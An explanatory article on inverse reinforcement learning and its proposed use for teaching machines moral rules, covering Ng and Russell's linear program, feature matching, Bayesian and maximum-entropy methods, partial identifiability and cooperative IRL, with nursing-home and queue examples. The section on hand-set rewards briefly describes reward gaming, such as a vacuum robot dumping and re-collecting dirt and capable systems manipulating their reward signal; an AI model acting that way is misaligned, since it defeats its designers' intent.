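# Learning moral rules from human supervision by inverse reinforcement learning, and its limits in changing environments

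## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why was it proposed for teaching machines morals?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer someone's goals from a record of what they did. The result is a reward function, which scores situations or actions. An agent with a reward function tries to maximize its total score over time. Computer scientists posed the problem in 1998 as a way to model the behaviour of people and animals, and soon used it to teach machines skills such as flying. From about 2015, some also proposed using it to teach machines moral standards that nobody can write out in full. The person who supplies the behaviour is the supervisor, and the machine that infers the reward function and then acts on it is the learner.

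A robot that brings medicine to nursing home residents would have to learn when to knock before entering a room. Appendix PP of the *State Operations Manual*, the US guidance for inspecting nursing homes, gives knocking and asking permission before entering as an example of how staff protect residents' private space. Good staff also know exceptions that this rule leaves out. They go straight in when someone is calling for help, and they may decide not to knock at three in the morning when they only need to glance at a sleeping resident.

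Researchers usually describe such a case as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choices made one after another. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the model has five parts. There is a set of states (the robot is in the corridor, the door is closed, no alarm is sounding) and a set of actions (knock, wait, enter, leave). The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next: a knock might bring an answer nine times in ten if the resident is awake. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The fourth part is the reward function. The last is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, that makes later rewards count for less. A rule that says which action to take in each state is a policy, and the value of a policy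 is the total reward it can be expected to bring:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on.

Designers often build the reward function from weighted features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as "medicine delivered" or "entered without permission". Suppose a delivery has a weight of 10, an entry without permission has a weight of −*p*, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot walks straight in, it receives −*p* now and the 10 one step later, for a total of 9 − *p*. If it knocks first and the resident answers at once, the delivery comes two steps later and is worth 8.1, so knocking is better whenever *p* is above 0.9. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody sets the rewards first, and the robot then searches for the best choices, typically by trial and error.

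In the inverse problem, the learner isn't told *p*, the penalty for an intrusion, but it can watch a nurse. The record of the situations the nurse met and the actions they took is called a demonstration. If a nurse who is choosing well knocks at a quiet door, the learner can infer that *p* is above 0.9. Suppose the same nurse goes in without knocking when an alarm sounds, and that reaching a resident in distress is worth 100. Going straight in then yields 90 − *p* and knocking first yields 81, so *p* must be below 9. The two demonstrations place *p* between 0.9 and 9 but don't determine its exact value. More than one reward function nearly always fits what the learner has seen.

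Kasenberg's blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) gives two reasons against having a robot copy a demonstrator such as the nurse. The robot may never see a demonstration for some of the situations it will meet, and it may be unable to perform the same actions, as when the demonstrator has legs and the robot has wheels. Arora and Doshi add a reason they trace to Russell, that a slight change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless while the reward function stays as good as it was. Suppose the robot has copied "knock once, wait five seconds, go in", and then moves to a ward where most residents are hard of hearing. It will now repeatedly enter rooms uninvited. A robot that has learned to assign a low reward to uninvited entry has a reason to knock again or flash a light. Much of the case for IRL in ethics rests on the prospect of transfer, which means using a reward function learned in one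 environment to choose actions in another.

### Where the method came from

Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, presented at a conference on computational learning theory. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell suggested that it could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, for which a reward function is hard to specify by hand. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A biologist cannot set a bee's reward function and can only try to infer it from the bee's behaviour.

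In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named two uses for the method. One was again to find out what a natural system is optimising. The other was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert. They argued for learning the reward rather than the policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

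The early successes of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) came in apprenticeship. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example of a task in which it is hard to specify how much weight each consideration should get. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner looks for the weights. According to Arora and Doshi, helicopter flight was the application that drew the most attention to the field. Researchers used IRL to learn an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Others used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes.

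None of this was about morality. In a flying lesson, the expert pilot's preferences are the standard, and it matters little whether the pilot is right to have them.

### Written rules and hand-set rewards

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically. In its older, top-down tradition, designers write rules or constraints and impose them on the system. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) acknowledges the advantages of this approach, since a written rule maps directly onto the principle it came from, and a regulator can read it and penalise a breach.

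They object that explicit rules cover too little and conflict with one another. Their example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Nobody has managed to give a robot a general definition of "harm", because the word means different things in different settings. Explicit rules also leave out whatever the people around the robot want but cannot put into words. And when two rules conflict, the machine's behaviour becomes hard to predict. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool circles it at the distance where the law to obey orders and the law to protect itself balance, which puts its human colleagues in great danger. The care robot would have the same problem if its rules were "always ask permission" and "never delay help". The designer can rank the rules, but people also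 disagree about the ranking.

A designer who gives up on rules can try to set the reward function by hand, but a machine can earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dirt it picks up. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The reward should have been for a clean floor. Listing more goals doesn't fully solve the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes programmers' lists of goals for self-driving cars, which always turn out to be incomplete. It also describes a researcher, Sadigh, who has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for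 something like a plastic bag in the wind.

Russell and colleagues argued more generally that it may not be practical to spell out human preferences explicitly for machines that act across many domains. Their document grew out of a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They used the law as an example. Nobody can yet turn a whole body of law into a utility function (the economist's near-equivalent of a reward function), and a literal translation would work badly anyway, because lawmakers count on people to interpret the text case by case, using background values that a machine may lack. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a sufficiently capable system may learn to manipulate its reward signal. Russell and colleagues therefore called for systems that acquire values while they run, and named IRL as one approach that may be viable.

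Russell made the same suggestion in an essay for Edge, an online magazine, using the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot learns that its owner wants coffee in some circumstances, without coming to want any for itself, and acts accordingly. Russell thought there was plenty of evidence to learn from, because most of what people have written or filmed concerns human actions and, just as important, other people's attitudes to those actions.

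In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell condensed the idea into three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) interprets "behaviour" broadly to include commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures, as well as choices. The uncertainty matters because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them. Russell and colleagues formalised this as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which human and machine are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) build on the three principles in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete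 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, though they note that the framework takes a utilitarian view of morality and that they may not endorse it.

In machine ethics, learning from behaviour is called a bottom-up approach, in contrast to writing rules for the machine to follow. Tennant and colleagues place inverse reinforcement learning at the bottom-up end of their scale, next to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's rankings of the models' answers. They say bottom-up methods can learn standards that are hard to formalise and can adapt as a society's morals evolve. But these methods need many examples, and someone who tampers with the data can corrupt what the machine learns. Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids that combine learning with explicit principles.

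### Preferences and moral rules

Russell and colleagues begin with the difficulty of encoding the law, but the method they then suggest infers *preferences*, which are different from moral rules. A moral rule requires, permits or forbids conduct in stated conditions, whether or not the agent wants to comply. A nurse at the end of a double shift may much prefer to enter without knocking, but the rule still applies.

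On Russell's account, the aim is for machines to predict what each person would want and to avoid catastrophe. Russell calls it a misunderstanding that the goal is to equip machines with ethics so that they can resolve moral dilemmas. An earlier version of the principles, in slides for a talk titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, referred to human "values", which the book changed to "preferences". In a passage that Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that "value" was meant only in the technical sense, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and that "preferences" avoids the moral overtones.

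The best-known advocate of learning from behaviour does not claim that it teaches morals, but others have made that claim or tested it. Kasenberg, who had doubts, reports in *AI Ethics* that people were promoting IRL as a key to AI ethics because a robot could watch people act and nobody would have to write down every norm. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), a learner applied IRL to the behaviour of Latino and White Americans, acquired a degree of altruism that reflected the group it had observed, and carried it over to new scenarios. A review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), lists seven papers that used IRL or a variant of it. It also remarks that some work on learning human norms looks more like learning preferences, giving the example of a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes.

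Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers a machine that follows only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well. That would remove many errors, but such people could still want to harm themselves or someone else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target altogether, and that AI systems should instead meet normative standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected. For the care robot, this would mean something closer to the inspectors' guidance than to any one nurse's habits.

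One defence of the moral proposal is that people who accept a rule mostly act on it, so a learner could infer the rule from their behaviour and record it as a large weight on a feature such as "entered without permission". This seems right, but it assumes that the supervisor knocks because of the rule, and teaching a machine to fly required no such assumption. Russell's Edge essay comes close to this point when it mentions customary international law, which looks at what states customarily do from a sense of obligation. A camera in the corridor can record what people customarily do, but it is much harder to record whether they act from a sense of obligation.

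Even if that assumption holds, three more doubts remain. Complex cases might take too long to teach. The example above had one unknown weight and two situations, whereas a real ward has residents with dementia, infections, visiting relatives and standing instructions, in every combination. The learner might also pick up the preferences of the one nurse it watched, including that nurse's shortcuts and favourites. Finally, what it learned might fail if the robot moves to a building where doors, alarms and residents behave differently, or if the home changes its rule about knocking after all the demonstrations were given.

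## How does a machine infer a reward from what a person does?

In the knocking example, we could put limits on the penalty for an intrusion by comparing totals by hand, but a problem with thousands of situations needs a general test. Ng and Russell gave one in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward function passes their test exactly when the observed behaviour is the best available under that reward. Most later methods build on this test or relax it.

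### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Suppose there are *n* states and the reward depends only on the state, so a vector R of *n* numbers describes the whole reward function. Suppose also that the learner knows the supervisor's entire policy. Let a₁ stand for whatever action the supervisor takes in each state, which can be "knock" at a closed door and "hand over the medicine" at the bedside. The matrix P₁ has one row per state, giving the probability of each next state after a₁. Pₐ does the same for some other action *a*.

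The derivation starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward received there and the discounted value of whatever comes next. For a person who always takes a₁, the values V of all the states satisfy

V = R + γP₁V

Collecting V on one side gives (I − γP₁)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Hence

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, which gives the expected number of times the person visits each state, with later visits counting for less.

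Always taking a₁ is optimal if the person could not do better, in any state, by taking another action once and then going back to a₁. In state *s* either choice brings R(s) now, plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Since R(s) and γ are the same on both sides, they drop out of the comparison, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Only the destinations matter:

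P₁V ≥ PₐV

Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action *a*

Each row of the inequality corresponds to a state, and the inequality must hold in every row. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R converts rewards into long-run values, and P₁ − Pₐ is the difference in where the two actions lead.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because the left side is then zero whatever the person did. So does any reward that is equal in all states, and if R passes, so does R multiplied by any positive number. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal too and is of no practical use.

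### Choosing one reward: the linear program

Ng and Russell therefore needed some way to choose among the rewards that pass. They used two rules of thumb: the reward should make the person's action clearly better than the next best one, and it should be small and simple. Together with the condition, these give a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

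maximise: (sum over all states of the gap between a₁ and the next best action) − λ × (sum of the absolute values of all rewards)

subject to: the condition above, and no reward larger than R_max in absolute value

The gap in a state is the smallest value, across all the other actions, of that state's entry on the left side of the condition. Without the bound R_max, the program could keep doubling every reward, and so the gap, without limit. The size penalty λ tends to push the rewards of most states to exactly zero. Neither rule follows from the demonstrations. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell acknowledged that other heuristics might be useful.

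For example, a person in a queue can either wait, which leads to the state "served fairly", or push ahead, which leads to the state "pushed someone". Both states are absorbing, meaning no later action leads out of them. The discount factor is 0.9, and the person waits.

An absorbing state that pays *r* at every step is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + …, or 10r. At the queue, the condition is therefore

10 × R(served) − 10 × R(pushed) ≥ 0

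In the two absorbing states, both actions lead to the same place, so the condition there is just 0 ≥ 0. The behaviour implies only that R(served) is at least as large as R(pushed).

The program now chooses the rewards, each between −1 and 1. Each unit added to R(served), or subtracted from R(pushed) below zero, widens the gap by 10 and adds λ to the penalty. If λ is between 0 and 10, the gap grows faster than the penalty, so the program sets both rewards at their bounds: +1 for "served fairly" and −1 for "pushed someone". Standing in the queue gets 0. If λ is above 10, the penalty grows faster than the gap and the program returns zero for everything, which is the degenerate solution again.

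The −1 comes from the bound and doesn't measure how bad pushing is. With a bound of 5, the program would return +5 and −5 for the same person in the same queue. Someone who finds pushing slightly rude and someone who regards it as a serious assault will both wait, so the program assigns pushing −1 for both of them. The data don't determine the minus sign either, because rewards of 0.5 and 0.4 also satisfy the condition. Komanduru and Honorio propose a different program, which requires each gap to be at least 1 and then makes the rewards as small as possible. For the choice in the queue, it returns a difference of 0.1 between the two outcomes, a twentieth of the difference that Ng and Russell's program returns.

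So the demonstration shows that pushing is no better than waiting, but not how wrong it is. This matters little if the learner only ever has to queue, but a care robot may have to choose between pushing past a visitor and letting a resident wait for an urgent drug, and its choice will then depend on the size of the penalty for pushing. To narrow down that size, the learner has to see the person trade one consideration against another. In the nurse's case, the alarm put an upper limit on the penalty, but even that limit depended on the rewards assumed for the other outcomes.

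### Too many states, and only a few recordings

The program above needs a separate reward for every state and complete knowledge of the policy. Ng and Russell gave two other algorithms that relax these requirements.

Their second algorithm handles state spaces that are too large to list, possibly infinite. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), where each φ is a feature and each α its weight. The policy's value is then the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature were the only reward. The problem therefore stays linear, and the program has to find *d* weights instead of one reward per state. Because it cannot check infinitely many states, it checks the condition on a sample of them.

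The third algorithm drops the assumption that the learner knows the expert's policy. The learner has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is the realistic case for human supervisors. The Gradient describes the algorithm as a loop. The learner starts with random weights and a random policy. It estimates how much reward the expert's trajectories collect under the current features, and runs many trials to estimate the same for its own policy. It then uses a linear program to find the weights under which the expert beats the learner's policies by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to its collection of policies. The learner then repeats the process, choosing weights that also account for why the expert didn't behave like the newly added policy.

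### Matching features instead of finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses almost the same loop but changes what counts as success. For each policy, Abbeel and Ng compute the feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy can be expected to collect:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights *w*, the value of a policy π is *w* · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any weights, so the learner can match the expert without knowing the expert's weights. If the learner's feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the learner's policy will be within ε of the expert's in value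 under those weights.

The loop stops when no weights make the expert better than all the policies found so far by more than ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds. The output is a collection of policies, which a designer can inspect to pick one. Alternatively, the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout.

In "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng tested their method in a simulated car that travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm used 15 features, five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and in the "nasty" style he hit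 as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced all five styles, the nasty one as readily as the nice one. It gave collisions a reward weight of +0.23 after the nasty driving and −0.08 after the nice driving.

The learned weights deserve less trust than the driving they produce. In the nice style, the penalty for a collision was less than twice the penalty for driving off the road on the left (weights of −0.077 and −0.044), a ratio that few careful drivers would endorse. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. That may be good enough for apprenticeship, but for teaching morals it gives up much of the appeal of IRL, which was that a learned reward could transfer to new environments.

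Feature matching also copies a person's lapses. Suppose the person in the queue pushes ahead one time in ten. The discounted time spent in "served fairly" is then 8.1, compared with 9 for someone who always waits, and the discounted time in "pushed someone" is 0.9. A learner can match these numbers by also pushing ahead one time in ten, and the method has no way to treat those pushes as mistakes.

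### People who sometimes get it wrong

To treat an action as a mistake, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces the person's actions. Ng and Russell's model is that the person always acts optimally. The usual alternative is that the person is noisily optimal, or "Boltzmann-rational": better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

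P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total expected reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all actions *a*′ available in *s*. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

Under this model, a person's lapses give information about the size of the difference between rewards, which perfect behaviour did not. In the queue, the difference in Q* between waiting and pushing is 9 × [R(served) − R(pushed)], since the outcome arrives one step later and is worth 10 times its reward per step. If the person waits on 95 occasions out of 100, the odds of waiting are 19 to 1, so 9β × [R(served) − R(pushed)] must equal the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. If β is 1, the two rewards differ by about 0.33. But the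 record determines only the product of β and this difference. If β is 10, the same record implies a difference of 0.033, so the learner cannot tell a reliable person who thinks pushing slightly wrong from an unreliable person who thinks it very wrong. Somebody must supply β, or at least assume that it is the same for all of the person's choices. It is also a serious question whether people err in the way the formula assumes.

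Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of noise into a method that doesn't pick a single reward function. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before it has seen any behaviour. It then multiplies the prior by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

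P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The result, called the posterior, describes how plausible each reward function is after the evidence. Suppose that in the queue all pairs of rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely at first, and that the person is infallible and waits. The demonstration rules out the half of the pairs in which pushing is better and leaves the rest equally likely. The average over the remaining pairs is +⅓ for "served fairly" and −⅓ for "pushed someone". These averages are closer to zero than the program's +1 and −1, but their scale still comes from the bound on the rewards. The learner also records how widely the possible rewards vary around them.

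A prior also lets the designer state outside knowledge explicitly. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter. For an adventure game, they use one that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure. They also state that Ng and Russell's program is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under one such prior, if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. The program's two rules of thumb therefore act as prior beliefs about the reward. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this interpretation to most IRL algorithms of the time.

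Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner with a distribution over rewards minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the average reward function, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. The proof treats the distribution as fixed, so it leaves out anything the learner could find out by asking. They tested their Bayesian method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two deliberately imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's program did, and produced better policies.

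The drawback is computation, because the learner has to solve a new decision problem for each candidate reward function before it can calculate how likely the demonstrations were. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by starting each solution from the previous one. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes each step much simpler and extends this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces.

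### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to feature matching and asked which behaviour the learner should choose when many different mixtures of policies match the expert's feature totals equally well. Their answer was the distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible, which in technical terms means the one with the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, it has a simple form:

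P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where *f* lists the feature totals along the path, θ the reward weights, and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To find the weights, the learner compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals that its current weights predict. It raises the weight of a feature that the person collects more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats. With certain outcomes the problem has no false peaks at which the search could get stuck.

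The formula resembles the one for a Boltzmann-rational person, but it applies to whole paths instead of single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. A learner using that model could mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

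They tested the method on the taxi drivers' routes, recorded by GPS from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. After training on a fifth of the trips, the model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. Assuming that drivers took the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the action-by-action model gave 77.3%. The improvement over the action-by-action model is small but statistically significant. The method's larger advantage may be that it allows for imperfect drivers and still yields one definite model of behaviour.

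The 2008 formula is only an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Its successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, assumes that at each step the person receives the reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Skalse and Abate suggest that, in humans, this could reflect a preference for plans that still work after a mistake. For example, a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this method the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

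### What no amount of watching can settle

More demonstrations usually can't single out the true reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, even with unlimited data, whole families of reward functions fit equally well, which is called partial identifiability. The paper allows the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, written R(s, a, s′), and identifies exactly which differences between reward functions can't be determined from behaviour.

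One such difference is potential shaping. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward of each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

After discounting, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s), so the terms added along any path sum to −Φ of the starting state. This shifts every policy's total reward from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

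In the program's answer for the queue, a person who has pushed loses 1 at every step from then on. Setting the potential of "pushed someone" to −10 and the other two to zero gives a new reward that takes away 9 at the moment of pushing and nothing afterwards. Both rewards total −9 and produce the same behaviour in the queue. But the new one treats the act of pushing as bad, while the original treats the lasting condition of having pushed someone as bad. Moral philosophers care about that difference, and it can't be inferred from any record of people queuing.

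A person's behaviour depends only on the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes, so the learner also cannot distinguish between rewards that value those outcomes differently but have the same average. Suppose that pushing makes somebody fall one time in a hundred. A reward of −1 for every push has the same average as a reward of −100 for a push that makes somebody fall and 0 for any other push. If a person never pushes, the learner cannot tell whether they object to pushing itself or only to the falls it causes.

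A third is scale, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution across chance outcomes and positive scaling. These differences are harmless while the environment stays the same, because the learner will prefer the same policies as the person whichever version it infers.

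How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, and the learner knows the noise level, unlimited data determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, so the learner ranks all policies correctly. A perfectly optimal person's behaviour identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest. If the queue example had a third option, asking politely to go first, a person who always waits would give the learner no reason to rank asking above pushing. This does no harm if the learner always finds the best policy, but Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often don't, and then the order of the second-best policies matters.

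Ties are a harder problem, because Ng and Russell's condition allows R(served) and R(pushed) to be equal, and a learner that settled on equality could push at any time without losing reward. To rule this out, the learner has to assume that the person would sometimes have pushed if pushing had been just as good. Skalse and Abate show that without an assumption of this kind, optimal behaviour doesn't even identify the best policies. Ng and Russell's program favours rewards without ties by maximising the gap between the person's action and the next best one.

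*Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes a recent line of work in which the learner estimates the whole set of reward functions that fit the person's behaviour and leaves the choice among them for later. This seems to represent a moral learner's evidence more accurately, since it keeps "pushing is wrong" and "injuries are bad" as separate possibilities. The reassuring results above hold only if the behavioural model is right and the learner acts in the environment where it watched the person. If a handrail made falls impossible, the two possibilities would lead to different actions. Such differences could also help the learner tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and that watching a person in several environments could remove some of them.

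## What changes when the person teaches on purpose?

So far the supervisor has simply done the job while the learner watched. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in this arrangement. The obvious one is that the robot adopts the reward function it infers, so in Russell's coffee example it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a constant objective of producing reward for the person.

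The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where to find the spare coffee, and demonstrate what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for, or try to make a cup itself under guidance. Standard IRL doesn't account for these explanations, questions, or guided attempts.

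### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) to make room for teaching. The game has these elements:

- S, the set of states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot. These can differ.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the dynamics, which now depend on what both players do.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. In the nursing home, θ could be *p*, the penalty for an intrusion.
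- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.
- γ, the discount factor.

A starting state and a θ are first drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards. Since both players' rewards depend on θ, the robot gains by learning it and the human gains by teaching it, without anyone having to program either goal. The game assumes a single human whose θ never changes, and both assumptions are harder to defend for moral rules.

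A solution is a pair of policies, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Finding the best pair is extremely hard in general, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have privately observed. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which the human knows from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that a single coordinator can make the decisions for both players. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it doesn't know θ. At every step, it gives the robot an action and gives the human a table that lists an action for each possible θ, such as one action if her penalty for intrusions is 1 and another if it is 5. The human then takes the action listed for her own θ.

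The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| possible hidden states. With 100 world states and four possible penalties as values of θ, there are 400.

The coordinator can summarize the past as a belief, a probability for each θ, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every human action. If two histories end in the same state with the same belief, the same expected rewards are achievable from then on. There is therefore always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything else. The human can also compute this belief, so she can choose actions for their effect on it.

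The problem is still hard to compute because the coordinator must choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| tables and, for each table, |Aᴿ| robot actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe. Each player can choose one of two ingredients or do nothing, so the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 choices per step with two possible recipes and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 with six. The standard exact method took about 4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four.

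Malik and colleagues found a way to shrink the planner's search. Once the planner has assumed how the robot will respond to each human action, it can calculate the best action for a human who knows θ and ignore every table that lists a different one. It then has to search only over the robot's own actions. Their method solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. It also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided the planner knows how her choices depend on the value of each action. They acknowledge that the method is still far from handling the continuous, high-dimensional real world.

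### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show that an expert who ignores the learner is not the best teacher. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. In the learning phase, she makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

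Suppose first that she ignores the robot. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples whenever θ is below ½. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly ½. A robot that expects this and sees two staples learns only that θ is below ½. It should then act on the average of its belief, which is ¼, for the reason Ramachandran and Amir gave. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth only 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, because 90 of a single product would be worth only 45.

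Now suppose that she knows how the robot will react. If she prefers staples, her totals over both phases, without discounting, are

two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

Making one of each is better when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, so when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a teacher who slightly prefers paperclips should make one of each as long as θ is below 51/92. At θ = 0.49, making one of each is worth 0.02 less to her immediately than making two staples, but it raises the overall total from 46.92 to 51. She accepts a slightly worse result now so that the robot doesn't make 90 staples when she likes paperclips almost as much.

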